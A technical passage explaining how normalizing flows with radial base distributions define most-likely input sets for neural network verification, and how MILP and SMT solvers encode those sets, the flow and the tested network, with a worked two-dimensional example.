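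A distribution is k-radial if its density depends only on the ℓk norm, so that p_B(z) = g(‖z‖ₖ) for some function g, called the radial profile. If g is strictly decreasing, the distribution is radial monotonic. The standard Gaussian is an example with k = 2. The Laplace distribution with independent coordinates, each with density e^(−|zᵢ|)/2, is an example with k = 1, because the product of the d densities is e^(−‖z‖₁)/2ᵈ.

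When g is decreasing, the density is above t exactly when the norm is below some radius r, so every upper density level set is a ball. (Balls in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have corners.) The probability of the ball is the probability that the norm is below r. The ball with probability q therefore has radius r(q), the q-quantile of the norm. The norm is a scalar random variable, and its distribution is often known.

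A designer can also start from the norm and construct the density. Let ρ be any probability density on the positive numbers, and let V(r) be the volume of the ball of radius r. The thin shell between r and r + dr must contain probability ρ(r)dr and has volume V′(r)dr. Spreading the probability evenly over the shell gives

g(r) = ρ(r) / V′(r).

In d dimensions, V(r) is (2r)ᵈ/d! for the ℓ1 norm and (2r)ᵈ for the ℓ∞ norm.

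For the Laplace distribution in two dimensions, the ball is a square standing on one corner, with area 2r², so V′(r) = 4r. The profile is g(r) = e^(−r)/4, and multiplying the two gives ρ(r) = r·e^(−r). Integrating ρ from 0 to r gives

P(‖z‖₁ ≤ r) = 1 − e^(−r)(1 + r).

Setting this to 0.9 and solving numerically gives r ≈ 3.89. For q = 0.5 the radius is 1.68, and for q = 0.99 it is 6.64. The 90% set has an area of 30.3, whereas an axis-aligned square centred on the origin needs an area of 35.3 to contain the same probability.

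The ℓ1 norm of a d-dimensional Laplace vector follows a gamma distribution with shape d, and any statistics library can compute its quantiles. For the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the 90% radius is about 820.

The solver handles the number r rather than ρ or g, so the norm distribution can contain exponentials and logarithms without making the constraints harder. VeriFlow takes advantage of this by learning ρ as a mixture of gamma distributions.

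### Why a constant determinant preserves level sets

The ball lives in latent space, but the user wants the most likely inputs in data space. Suppose |det J_F| is the same everywhere, and let c be one divided by it. The change-of-variables formula then becomes

p(x) = c · p_B(z), with z = F⁻¹(x).

So p(x) > t exactly when p_B(z) > t/c. The points above the threshold t in data space are therefore the images under F of the points above the threshold t/c in latent space. The two sets also have the same probability, since x lies in F(S) exactly when z lies in S. For a radial monotonic base distribution, this gives

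UDL(q) of the learned distribution = F({z : ‖z‖ₖ < r(q)}).

If the base is the two-dimensional Laplace, the user can specify the 90% set in data space by requiring ‖z‖₁ ≤ 3.89 and x = F(z), without computing the set's shape, its area or the density at its edge. If F doubles areas, for example, the set's area grows from 30.3 to 60.5 and the density at its edge falls from 0.0051 to 0.0026, but the bound on ‖z‖₁ stays at 3.89. Using ≤ instead of < adds only the boundary, which has probability zero.

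In their 2025 paper on uniformly scaling flows, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested how well the latent norm ranks points by true density, again using the mixture of two Gaussians with different spreads. With a constant determinant, the norm rose as the true density fell in every setting from 2 to 128 dimensions. With affine coupling, this relationship held in lower dimensions but broke down at 128, perhaps partly because that flow is numerically unstable.

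The proof concerns the learned distribution, and a constant determinant limits which distributions a flow can learn. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) explains the limit by dividing data space and latent space into small cells of equal volume. A flow that preserves volume can, at best, rearrange the cells. The training loss is lowest when the densest data cell moves to the densest latent cell, the second densest to the second densest, and so on. The learned distribution then ranks the cells correctly by density, but its density values are those of the base distribution. With a fixed Gaussian base, some error therefore remains for most data distributions, however large the network.

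As a remedy, Draxler and colleagues propose learning the distribution of the latent norm. They show that this can be done even after training, because the best rearrangement is the same for every rotationally symmetric base whose density falls with distance. They left the implementation to others. Abu Zaid and colleagues write that their own experiments had already led them to learn the norm distribution in VeriFlow.

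Continuity imposes a second limit, even with a learned norm distribution. A ball is connected, so a continuous flow maps it to a connected set. If the data form two separate clusters, the 90% set must include a bridge between them, and a verifier may return counterexamples from that bridge. In a related result, Draxler and colleagues prove that a smooth flow with a constant determinant has exactly as many density peaks as its base distribution.

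They suggest a base distribution with several peaks, but then the level set is generally not a ball or even an exact union of balls. It is simpler to train one flow per cluster, as Abu Zaid and colleagues do with the MNIST digits, and then run one query per flow. If each flow's level set contains 90% of its class, together the sets contain at least 90% of all inputs.

### Constraints for the ball

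The choice of norm affects how easily a solver can handle the ball. The table also lists the tail, where the norm must be at least r.

| Norm of the base | Ball: norm at most r | Tail: norm at least r |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2d bounds, −r ≤ zᵢ ≤ r | 2d alternatives, each one linear inequality |
| ℓ1 | 2d + 1 inequalities and d extra variables | The same number of extra variables or more, and d binary choices |
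| ℓ2 | One quadratic inequality | One nonconvex quadratic inequality |

The ℓ∞ ball is a box, which every verifier accepts as an input set. The ℓ1 ball is harder to write down because absolute values are not linear. Replacing each |zᵢ| with either zᵢ or −zᵢ gives one linear inequality, such as z₁ − z₂ ≤ r, for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs. There are four inequalities in two dimensions and about 10²³⁶ for MNIST.

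Extra variables solve the problem. Give each coordinate a variable uᵢ and require

uᵢ ≥ zᵢ, uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ, u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r.

If z lies in the ball, setting uᵢ = |zᵢ| satisfies all of these inequalities. Conversely, any solution has uᵢ ≥ |zᵢ|, so the absolute values sum to at most r. For MNIST, this takes 1,569 inequalities and 784 extra variables, with no "or" choices. The trick is standard in optimisation. *Tips and tricks*, Bhatia's guide to the modelling language JuMP, includes norms among the expressions that auxiliary variables make linear.

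Some verifiers still can't take the ℓ1 ball as an input set. For the 2024 version of *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues used ERAN, a bound-propagation tool, in a mode that accepts only zonotopes, the shapes that an affine map can make from a box. Above two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is not a zonotope because it has triangular faces, and every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. They considered a base distribution with the ℓ∞ norm, but early experiments suggested that it would fit the data less well. Tools that accept more general sets had efficiency problems, so they verified only part of the level set.

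A user could instead enclose the ℓ1 ball in the box −r ≤ zᵢ ≤ r. Any proof over the box also covers the ball, but a counterexample may lie outside the ball. In two dimensions the box has twice the ball's area, and the ratio grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

The Gaussian's ball is z₁² + … + z_d² ≤ r², a convex constraint that linear arithmetic cannot express. Some commercial optimisers accept it, but neural network verifiers generally focus on piecewise-linear constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an SMT-based verifier that separates constraints that case analysis can reduce to linear ones from all other nonlinear constraints. When the verifier passes a problem to a MILP solver, it can only replace the other nonlinear constraints with looser linear ones. Its procedure for tightening these approximations step by step supports only the sigmoid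 and tanh.

With a Gaussian base, a user can do something similar by enclosing the ball in a shape with flat faces. In two dimensions the 90% disc has radius 2.15, and a regular octagon around it has only about 5% more area. In many dimensions a close fit requires far too many faces, so it is better to choose the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm before training.

### Constraints for the tail

Some queries concern unlikely inputs, where a classifier should not be very confident because it has seen few or no examples. To check this, Abu Zaid and colleagues queried the least likely 10% of the distribution, excluding the least likely 1% because the full tail is unbounded. With the two-dimensional Laplace base, this set is 3.89 ≤ ‖z‖₁ ≤ 6.64.

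The lower limit makes the set nonconvex. The points (4, 0) and (−4, 0) both belong to it, but their midpoint, the origin, does not. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" always describe a convex set, so the constraints for this set must also use "or".

Changing the last constraint for the ball to u₁ + … + u_d ≥ r doesn't work, because each uᵢ only has to be at least |zᵢ|. Even z = 0 would satisfy the constraints if the uᵢ were large enough. The lp_solve manual page *Absolute values* describes the same difficulty in optimisation, where the inequalities work for minimising an absolute value but maximising one requires a binary variable.

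MOSEK's *Mixed integer optimization* gives an exact version. It splits each coordinate into a positive and a negative part and uses a binary variable bᵢ to force one of them to zero:

zᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻, 0 ≤ zᵢ⁺ ≤ M·bᵢ, 0 ≤ zᵢ⁻ ≤ M·(1 − bᵢ).

The sum zᵢ⁺ + zᵢ⁻ then equals |zᵢ|, and summing over all coordinates gives the exact norm, which the user can require to be at least r. The constant M must be at least the largest possible |zᵢ|. Trimming the tail provides a suitable value, because no coordinate can then exceed the outer radius, here 6.64. A much larger M is also valid but can cause numerical errors. For example, if the solver accepts 0.000001 as zero and M is a million, a part that should be zero can be as large as 1.

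An SMT solver can treat |zᵢ| as the maximum of zᵢ and −zᵢ. For y = max(a, b), Marabou adds the inequalities y ≥ a and y ≥ b at the start and later splits into the cases y ≤ a and y ≤ b. With a = zᵢ and b = −zᵢ, the first two inequalities describe the ball, so only the tail needs the case split.

With the ℓ1 norm, a solver may have to search up to 2ᵈ combinations of signs. The ℓ∞ norm is much easier because its tail only requires zᵢ ≥ r or zᵢ ≤ −r for at least one coordinate. A user can run each alternative as a separate query with a convex input set. MNIST would need 1,568 such queries, which could run in parallel.

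### When the most likely set has a hole

A learned norm distribution may give a profile g that is not decreasing, and then the upper density level set is not a ball. In the 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues got their best image results with a log-normal norm distribution, in which the logarithm of the norm is Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. They chose it because it keeps latent norms small in high dimensions. They note that its profile falls to zero at the origin, so the exact level set excludes a small inner ball.

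The formula for g shows how small. Dividing the log-normal density by V′(r), which is proportional to r^(d−1), gives

log g(r) = constant − d·log r − (log r − μ)²/(2σ²).

This is largest at r* = exp(μ − dσ²). In the 100 dimensions that Abu Zaid and colleagues used for verification, r* is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The excluded ball is even smaller, so they were right to ignore it.

In two dimensions r* is 1.65, which is not negligible. The most likely 90% of the distribution lies between radius 0.53 and 5.17. Filling in the hole in the middle would add only 0.05% probability and about 1% to the area. But the most likely 1% is a thin ring between radius 1.63 and 1.67, while the ball that contains 1% of the probability has radius 0.85. The two don't overlap, so a query over the ball would miss all of the most likely 1%.

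The likelihoods in the 2024 version follow a similar pattern. The log-normal scored best of three base distributions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the hole is negligible, and worst on all three two-dimensional datasets.

Gamma distributions can cause the same problem. A gamma norm distribution with shape a and scale θ has a profile proportional to r^(a−d)·e^(−r/θ), which decreases everywhere if a ≤ d. If a > d, the profile is zero at the origin and peaks at r = θ(a − d). The profile of a mixture decreases everywhere if all its shapes are at most d. Otherwise, the user needs to compute g to check whether it does.

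If g rises somewhere, the level set is still a collection of shells, one for each interval of r on which g(r) > t. Abu Zaid and colleagues give the threshold for this general case as the (1 − q)-quantile of g(‖z‖ₖ), which a user can estimate by sampling z. Each shell has the same form as a trimmed tail and needs the same constraints. For a proof, the user can instead verify the whole ball out to the outermost radius, since it contains every shell.

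### When the determinant varies

The earlier one-dimensional flow, with F(z) = 2z for positive z and F(z) = z/2 for negative z, is piecewise affine, but its determinant varies, so its most likely inputs don't correspond to a ball in latent space. For some flows of this kind, MILP constraints can still represent the level set exactly.

*LU-Net* (Chan, Penquitt and Gottschalk, 2023) gives the determinant of a network of LU layers as the product of the diagonal entries of the U matrices and the slopes of the activation functions. The 2024 version of *VeriFlow* proves that the log-density of a piecewise affine flow is piecewise affine if the log-density of the base distribution is. The constraint below is derived from these two results but is not taken from either paper.

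Let F consist of LU layers with leaky ReLUs of slope α, running from latent space to data. If K(z) is the number of inactive units, those with negative inputs, when the flow's input is z, then

log |det J_F(z)| = C + K(z)·log α,

where C is the sum of log |Uᵢᵢ| over all layers. Additive coupling layers can be mixed in, since they contribute zero. With a Laplace base, the log-density of x = F(z) is

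log p(x) = −‖z‖₁ − d·log 2 − C − K(z)·log α.

Requiring this to be at least log t and collecting the constants into a single number τ gives

‖z‖₁ − K(z)·log(1/α) ≤ τ.

So each inactive unit increases the permitted norm by log(1/α), because it compresses volume and thereby raises the density. A MILP encoding of the flow already has a binary variable bⱼ for each leaky ReLU, equal to 1 when the unit is active, and K(z) is the sum of the terms 1 − bⱼ. With the variables uᵢ from before, the level set takes one linear inequality:

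u₁ + … + u_d − log(1/α)·Σⱼ(1 − bⱼ) ≤ τ.

The solver may count a unit whose input is exactly zero as either active or inactive, which affects only the borders between regions.

The one-dimensional flow F is a leaky ReLU with α = 1/4 followed by a doubling, so log(1/α) = 1.39. With a Laplace base, the latent ball that contains 90% of the probability is |z| ≤ 2.30, which F maps to the interval from −1.15 to 4.61. The true level set has τ = 1.83, so z runs from −(1.83 + 1.39) = −3.22 to 1.83, and x runs from −1.61 to 3.67. Both intervals contain 90% of the probability, but the true level set has length 5.27 and the image of the ball has length 5.76.

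Larger flows have no simple formula for τ, but the user can estimate it by drawing many vectors z from the base distribution, computing the left side of the inequality for each, and taking the q-quantile. With 100,000 draws and q = 0.9, the probability of the resulting set is usually within 0.2 percentage points of the target.

A varying determinant also restricts the base distribution, because log g itself then appears in the constraint and must be piecewise affine. With a constant determinant, the constraint depends only on the radius. The piecewise-affine requirement rules out the Gaussian, the log-normal and most mixtures of gammas. The set can also be nonconvex, so bound propagation has to start from a larger set that contains it. The only general limit on the norm is τ plus log(1/α) for each unit in the flow. For a single layer of 784 units with α = 0.1, this adds 1,805 to the radius.

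Training is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues rejected the leaky ReLU because its slope is constant on each side of zero, so the gradient gives no information about how to improve the slopes' contribution to the determinant. They instead used the leaky softplus, a smooth version that linear constraints cannot express exactly, and obtained better likelihoods on images than a RealNVP flow with about the same number of parameters.

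## Encoding the flow and the network together

The solver receives the latent ball, the flow and the network under test as a single list of constraints, in which the flow's output x is also the network's input. Almost all the constraints are linear equations or inequalities. Only the ReLUs need special treatment, so how the user encodes them largely determines how hard the problem is to solve.

### Two ways to write a ReLU

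Let a be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and let y be its output. An SMT solver can take the definition almost as it stands:

(a ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (a ≥ 0 and y = a).

Both cases give y = 0 when a = 0, so their overlap does not create a conflict. Xie and colleagues use an equivalent formula and prove, layer by layer, that joining the formulas of all neurons with "and" reproduces the network exactly. Once the inputs are fixed, the only solution gives every other variable the value its neuron computes. The same holds for several networks at once, so the formulas for F and f can share the variables x.

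MILP has no "or" and uses the ReLU's binary variable b instead, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. The encoding also needs two positive numbers M₀ and M₁ such that a always lies between −M₀ and M₁. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use these constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ M₁·b, y ≤ a + M₀·(1 − b).

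If b = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ a. Together with y ≥ a, this gives y = a, and y ≥ 0 then gives a ≥ 0. The constraint y ≤ M₁ has no effect, because a never exceeds M₁. If b = 0, the constraints y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 give y = 0, and y ≥ a then gives a ≤ 0. The last constraint only requires a ≥ −M₀, which always holds. The name "big-M" comes from these constants, which are large enough that the constraint for the other case has no effect.

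A leaky ReLU with slope α works the same way. Its constraints are y ≥ αa, y ≥ a, y ≤ αa + (1 − α)·M₁·b and y ≤ a + (1 − α)·M₀·(1 − b).

If a ReLU's input a cannot change sign within its bounds, the ReLU needs no binary variable, because its output y is either always a or always 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such a ReLU stable. They could verify networks with over 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large fraction were stable on the small boxes around individual images.

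The constants must be true bounds. If a can reach 3.89 but the user sets M₁ = 1, the constraints y ≥ a and y ≤ 1 silently remove every input with a > 1. The solver then misses any counterexample among those inputs and may report a false proof. The SMT formula does not have this problem because it contains no bounds.

### How loose bounds weaken the relaxation

The linear relaxation, in which each b can take any value between 0 and 1, allows outputs that the network can't produce. For a given a, the largest y it allows is

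y = M₁·(a + M₀) / (M₀ + M₁).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, this line encloses a triangle with corners (−M₀, 0), (0, 0) and (M₁, M₁). The true ReLU follows the triangle's two lower sides. At a = 0 its output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to M₀M₁/(M₀ + M₁). This upper limit is 0.5 if both constants are 1, and 500 if both are 1,000. With the larger constants, the relaxation barely constrains the output until the solver fixes b.

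The choice of M probably distorted an early comparison between the two approaches. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested solvers on two aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. They asked eight simple questions about whether an output could reach a given value, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five, which required case splitting. But its encoding used a single "very large" M instead of separate bounds for each neuron.

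Tjeng and colleagues computed those bounds, and their MILP verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a classifier mislabel an image. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but they suggest that Gurobi's trouble came at least partly from the constant.

Solving two linear programs for each neuron, to find its smallest and largest inputs, gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for ReLUs whose input could still be either positive or negative. On one MNIST classifier, this reduced the average time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image, and the main solve took about 0.1 seconds either way.

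Even the best possible constants can leave the linear relaxation looser than necessary. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that the triangle is the tightest linear description of a ReLU in terms of a and y alone, but not in terms of the inputs that make up a. Suppose a = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1, so that a lies between −1.5 and 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a is −0.5 and the triangle allows y = 0.25. But every true input-output pair satisfies y ≤ 0.5·x₂, and adding this inequality would force y to zero at this point.

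The gap grows with the number of inputs. If a is the sum of 784 inputs that can each range from −1 to 1, and their values alternate between 1 and −1, the big-M relaxation allows y = 392, while the tightest linear description allows only y = 0. Conditioners that read hundreds of pixels compute sums of this kind. Anderson and colleagues derive the missing inequalities for inputs in a box. There are too many to list in advance, but their method quickly finds the ones that the current solution violates. Adding a few rounds of these inequalities sped up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on some MNIST verification problems.

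With an ℓ1 ball, the user can get much better bounds for the first ReLUs of the flow at no extra cost. Let a = w·z + c be the input of a ReLU in the first conditioner, where w already includes any affine map before it. Over the ball of radius r, a ranges exactly over

c ± r·max|wᵢ|,

because the best way to increase a is to spend the whole norm on the coordinate with the largest weight. Interval arithmetic over the surrounding box gives c ± r·Σ|wᵢ| instead. If the conditioner reads 392 coordinates with equal weights, the interval is 392 times as wide as it needs to be. Deeper ReLUs have no such formula, so their bounds have to come from propagation or linear programs.

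### What a coupling layer adds

The coordinates that an additive coupling layer leaves unchanged need no new variables. Each changed coordinate needs one equation, v = u + m, where m is a weighted sum of the outputs of the conditioner's last ReLUs. The layer's only nonlinear constraints therefore come from the ReLUs in its conditioner, and its invertibility does not make the problem larger.

Affine maps add only equations. In a VeriFlow block, A⁻¹ ∘ C ∘ A, the solver doesn't need the inverse matrix, because A·v = w defines the same block output v as v = A⁻¹·w, where w is the output of the coupling layer C. This is useful when A is close to singular and inverting it would introduce rounding errors.

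The table counts what each part adds to a MILP before the solver simplifies it. Stable ReLUs reduce the number of binary variables.

| Part | Continuous variables | Binary variables | Equations | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball in d dimensions | 2d | 0 | 0 | 2d + 1 |
| Affine map on d coordinates | d | 0 | d | 0 |
| Additive coupling layer with k ReLUs that changes c coordinates | 2k + c | Up to k | k + c | 4k |
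| Network under test with n ReLUs and o outputs | 2n + o | Up to n | n + o | 4n |
| Negated postcondition, if it is one inequality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each ReLU has two continuous variables, one for its input and one for its output, and one equation that computes the input. The SMT encoding keeps the continuous variables and equations but replaces each ReLU's binary variable and four inequalities with one "or" formula.

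In their 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues verified classifiers of 10 × 10-pixel digits using flows with three coupling layers and 100 neurons. Suppose that each conditioner has one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, that each coupling layer changes half the coordinates, and that four affine maps remain after merging neighbouring ones. Encoding the ball and the flow then requires 1,350 continuous variables, at most 300 binary variables, 850 equations and 1,401 inequalities. The classifier adds further variables and constraints.

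Convolutional layers have few weights but many ReLUs, because each position in the image has its own value and needs its own variables. A single layer with 32 channels on a 28 × 28 image has 25,088 ReLUs.

Using a network more than once multiplies the variables in the same way. A robustness query compares the classifier's outputs on two images, so it needs two copies of the classifier but only one of the flow. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from decision-making, in which a tool encoded a ReLU network for 500 samples. The problem grew from 500 variables to 5.9 million, with 7.8 million constraints, and the solver had not finished after two hours.

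Some verifiers accept only a plain chain of layers, so they can't use a skip connection to carry a coordinate u past the conditioner. The user can pass u through the conditioner's layers instead. If u is never below −M₀, then ReLU(u + M₀) − M₀ equals u. The extra ReLU is stable, so the verifier doesn't have to split it into cases.

### How solvers split cases

The obvious way to solve the SMT encoding is to choose a case for every ReLU and check the resulting inequalities with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), a textbook, gives the number of on-off patterns as one reason this approach doesn't scale to large networks. In the comparison on the aircraft networks, two general SMT solvers answered none of the eight questions within four hours, and two others answered two each.

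Reluplex puts off splitting by repairing its trial values first. It treats the ReLU's input a and output y as separate variables that may temporarily violate y = max(0, a). The simplex part keeps all the equations true and brings any out-of-bounds variable back by adjusting another variable in the same equation. If every variable that could help is already at its limit, the constraints have no solution. Once all values are within bounds, Reluplex looks for a ReLU that still violates y = max(0, a) and changes one of its two values to match the other. It then returns to the simplex part to fix any variables this pushed out of bounds.

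Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), asking for an x between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5. (They describe the output as always equal to the input, which is true only when x isn't negative.) The search goes as follows:

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so Reluplex raises the output of the ReLU that reads x to 0.5.
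3. That ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well.
4. The input of this ReLU must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The input of the other ReLU must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5.
5. The other ReLU's output is still 0, which is correct for an input of −0.5. All the constraints hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

No split was needed. When repairs keep undoing each other, Reluplex splits a ReLU after its fifth repair, into a case with a ≤ 0 and a case with a ≥ 0. Each case tightens a bound, which may tighten the bounds of other variables and make more ReLUs stable. On the aircraft networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. If the bounds contradict each other, the solver finds which split caused the contradiction. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits is the cause, the solver can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once, without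 trying their other cases.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, but its current version searches differently. Wu and colleagues describe DeepSoI, which adds up how far all the ReLUs are from being satisfied and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it gets stuck, it splits the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Marabou also propagates linear bounds through the network each time the search reaches a new state. It expresses each split as a change of bounds on existing variables, so the simplex solver never adds equations during the search, which more than halved its running time.

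Branch and bound does much the same in MILP. The solver keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the full relaxation, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and solve its relaxation.
2. If the relaxation has no solution, discard the subproblem, since it can't contain a counterexample.
3. If every binary variable in the solution is 0 or 1, stop, because the solution is a counterexample.
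4. Otherwise choose a binary variable with a fractional value, and add two subproblems to the list, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.

Fixing b splits the ReLU into the same two cases as in Reluplex. If the list runs out, the solver has proved the property. A user can also ask for the largest violation instead of any counterexample. The solver then keeps the worst real violation found so far and discards every subproblem whose relaxation can't exceed it. This takes longer but shows by how much the property holds or fails.

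Neither approach is always faster. Wu and colleagues found that Marabou and Gurobi tend to do well on different problems, so Marabou has an optional mode in which it computes the bounds and passes the big-M encoding to Gurobi.

### An example worked to the end

Take the two-dimensional Laplace base distribution, whose most likely 90% is the ball |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 3.89. The flow has one coupling layer with one ReLU, and the network under test has one ReLU:

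x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁), f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The property is f(x) ≤ 5 for every x in the 90% set. Let h be the output of the flow's ReLU, s the input of the network's ReLU, and y the network's output.

The big-M constants come from interval arithmetic. In the ball, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −3.89 and 3.89, so h lies between 0 and 3.89, and x₂ between −3.89 and 7.78. Then s = x₁ − x₂ lies between −3.89 − 7.78 = −11.67 and 3.89 + 3.89 = 7.78. The full encoding, with binary variables b₁ and b₂, is:

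| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Ball | u₁ ≥ z₁, u₁ ≥ −z₁, u₂ ≥ z₂, u₂ ≥ −z₂, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3.89 |
| Flow, linear part | x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + h |
| Flow, ReLU | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z₁, h ≤ 3.89·b₁, h ≤ z₁ + 3.89·(1 − b₁) |
| Network, linear part | s = x₁ − x₂ |
| Network, ReLU | y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ 7.78·b₂, y ≤ s + 11.67·(1 − b₂) |
| Negated property | y ≥ 5 |

A violation means y > 5, but MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities. A proof can safely use y ≥ 5 instead, because if no input reaches 5, none exceeds it.

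Interval arithmetic alone gives y ≤ 7.78, which is inconclusive. This bound comes from setting z₁ = 3.89, z₂ = −3.89 and h = 0 at the same time. No point in the ball has both z₁ = 3.89 and z₂ = −3.89, and if z₁ were 3.89, h would also be 3.89.

The linear relaxation does better because it contains the ball itself. Substituting the equations gives s = z₁ − z₂ − h. Since h ≥ 0, z₁ ≤ u₁ and −z₂ ≤ u₂,

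s ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3.89.

So the relaxation already has the right limit for s, but it still overestimates y. At s = 3.89, the constraints y ≤ 7.78·b₂ and y ≤ 3.89 + 11.67·(1 − b₂) allow y to be as large as 6.22, when b₂ = 0.8. This is also above 5, so the solver can't yet discard the problem. The relaxation reaches 6.22 at z = (0, −3.89), where the real network outputs only 3.89.

The solver therefore splits on b₂. If b₂ = 0, then y ≤ 0, and if b₂ = 1, then y ≤ s ≤ 3.89. Both cases contradict y ≥ 5, so the property is proved. The solver never has to split on the flow's ReLU, because the proof needs only h ≥ 0, which holds whether that ReLU is active or inactive. The bound of 3.89 is exact, since z = (0, −3.89) reaches it.

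Evidence like the chain of inequalities that limits s lets someone check the result without repeating the search. Marabou has a mode that records such a combination of constraints for every closed case.

Better constants would have made even this split unnecessary. Maximising s with a linear program before building the encoding gives an upper bound of 3.89 instead of 7.78. The constraint for the network's ReLU then becomes y ≤ 3.89·b₂, so y can't exceed 3.89 even if b₂ is fractional. This extra linear program replaces the two that the split required. In a larger network, one better bound may avoid many more splits, but the user has to compute bounds for many neurons without knowing which will help.

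A user without a flow might describe the data by its range instead. Over the 90% set, x₁ and x₂ both run from −3.89 to 3.89, so the smallest box containing the set is the square [−3.89, 3.89]². At the corner x = (3.89, −3.89) of this square, f(x) is 7.78, so the property fails on the square.

Running the flow backwards shows how unusual this counterexample is. It gives z₁ = 3.89 and z₂ = −3.89 − 3.89 = −7.78, so the latent norm is 11.67, three times the radius of the ball. With the formula for the two-dimensional Laplace distribution, the probability of a norm at least this large is

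e^(−11.67)·(1 + 11.67) ≈ 0.0001.

A solver could return any other violation in the square instead, but none is in the 90% set. Every point in the square with x₁ − x₂ > 5 has x₁ > 1.11, so its latent norm is above 1.11 + 5 = 6.11. The square has twice the area of the 90% set, and all the violations lie in the half outside that set.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on the chosen probability. In this example, the largest output over a ball of radius r is r, so the property holds up to r = 5, which corresponds to the most likely 96% of inputs. At 99%, the radius is 6.64, and the solver would find a counterexample such as z = (0, −6), for which f(x) = 6.

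### Encoding F or its inverse

The example encodes F, computing x from z. A user could instead compute z = F⁻¹(x) and require z to lie in the ball. For additive coupling, the constraints relating z and x are the same in both directions, so the two encodings have the same size.

The two encodings differ in the bounds the solver starts with. When it encodes F, the ball limits each latent coordinate to between −r and r, and the solver derives bounds on x from there. When it encodes F⁻¹, it needs a range for x from another source, such as the limits on pixel values.

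In the example, starting from the square around the 90% set puts s between −7.78 and 7.78 instead of −11.67 and 7.78. The relaxation then gives y ≤ 5.83 instead of 6.22, which is slightly better but still inconclusive. This improvement depends on knowing the smallest square that contains the set. If the user knows only that x₁ and x₂ lie between −100 and 100, interval arithmetic only bounds s between −200 and 200, and the relaxation allows y to reach 102. One split on the network's ReLU still completes the proof in both cases, but in a large network such loose bounds would lead to many more splits.

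An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. They verified an MNIST classifier on small boxes around test images, then repeated the test with bounds computed over all possible images, adding the box only afterwards. The average number of subproblems rose from 2 to 650, and the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not including about an hour spent once on bounds that all the images could share. Encoding F⁻¹ has a similar disadvantage, since the solver computes its bounds over all allowed x and applies the ball later. But the slowdown may be smaller, because a ball that contains 90% of the probability is a much weaker restriction than a small box that tightly limits every pixel.

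The choice between F and F⁻¹ matters even more for a verifier based on bound propagation. With F, the flow and the network form a single chain, f(F(z)), and the verifier propagates the ball, or a box around it, through the chain to bound the final output. With F⁻¹, the flow and the network both take x as input, much as in the autoencoder queries of Xie and colleagues. The ball is then a condition on the flow's output, and ordinary propagation does not use this condition when computing bounds for f. In the example, such a verifier would compute bounds over the whole square, and no amount of splitting could prove the property there, because (3.89, −3.89) violates it.

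Some newer methods can use such conditions. *CLIP-and-Verify* uses linear constraints to cut away irrelevant parts of the input region during branch and bound and to tighten bounds inside the network. Marabou can also propagate bounds backwards from a network's output. These methods could use the ball to remove parts of the data space to which the flow assigns low probability, although the cuts will be only as tight as the bounds on F⁻¹.

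Encoding F has its own weakness in high dimensions. A single latent coordinate can account for the whole norm, so each coordinate ranges from −r to r. For the 90% ball of a 784-dimensional Laplace base, that range is about −820 to 820, although the coordinates of a typical point have an average absolute value of about 1. Interval arithmetic that starts from these ranges will usually give pixel bounds far outside 0 to 1, which then become the input bounds for the network under test.

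With a MILP or SMT solver, the user can encode F with the ball on z and also require 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel, which adds no variables or ReLUs. The solver can then compute the flow's constants from the ball and the constants for the network under test from the pixel range, and it can use either set of bounds to tighten the other.

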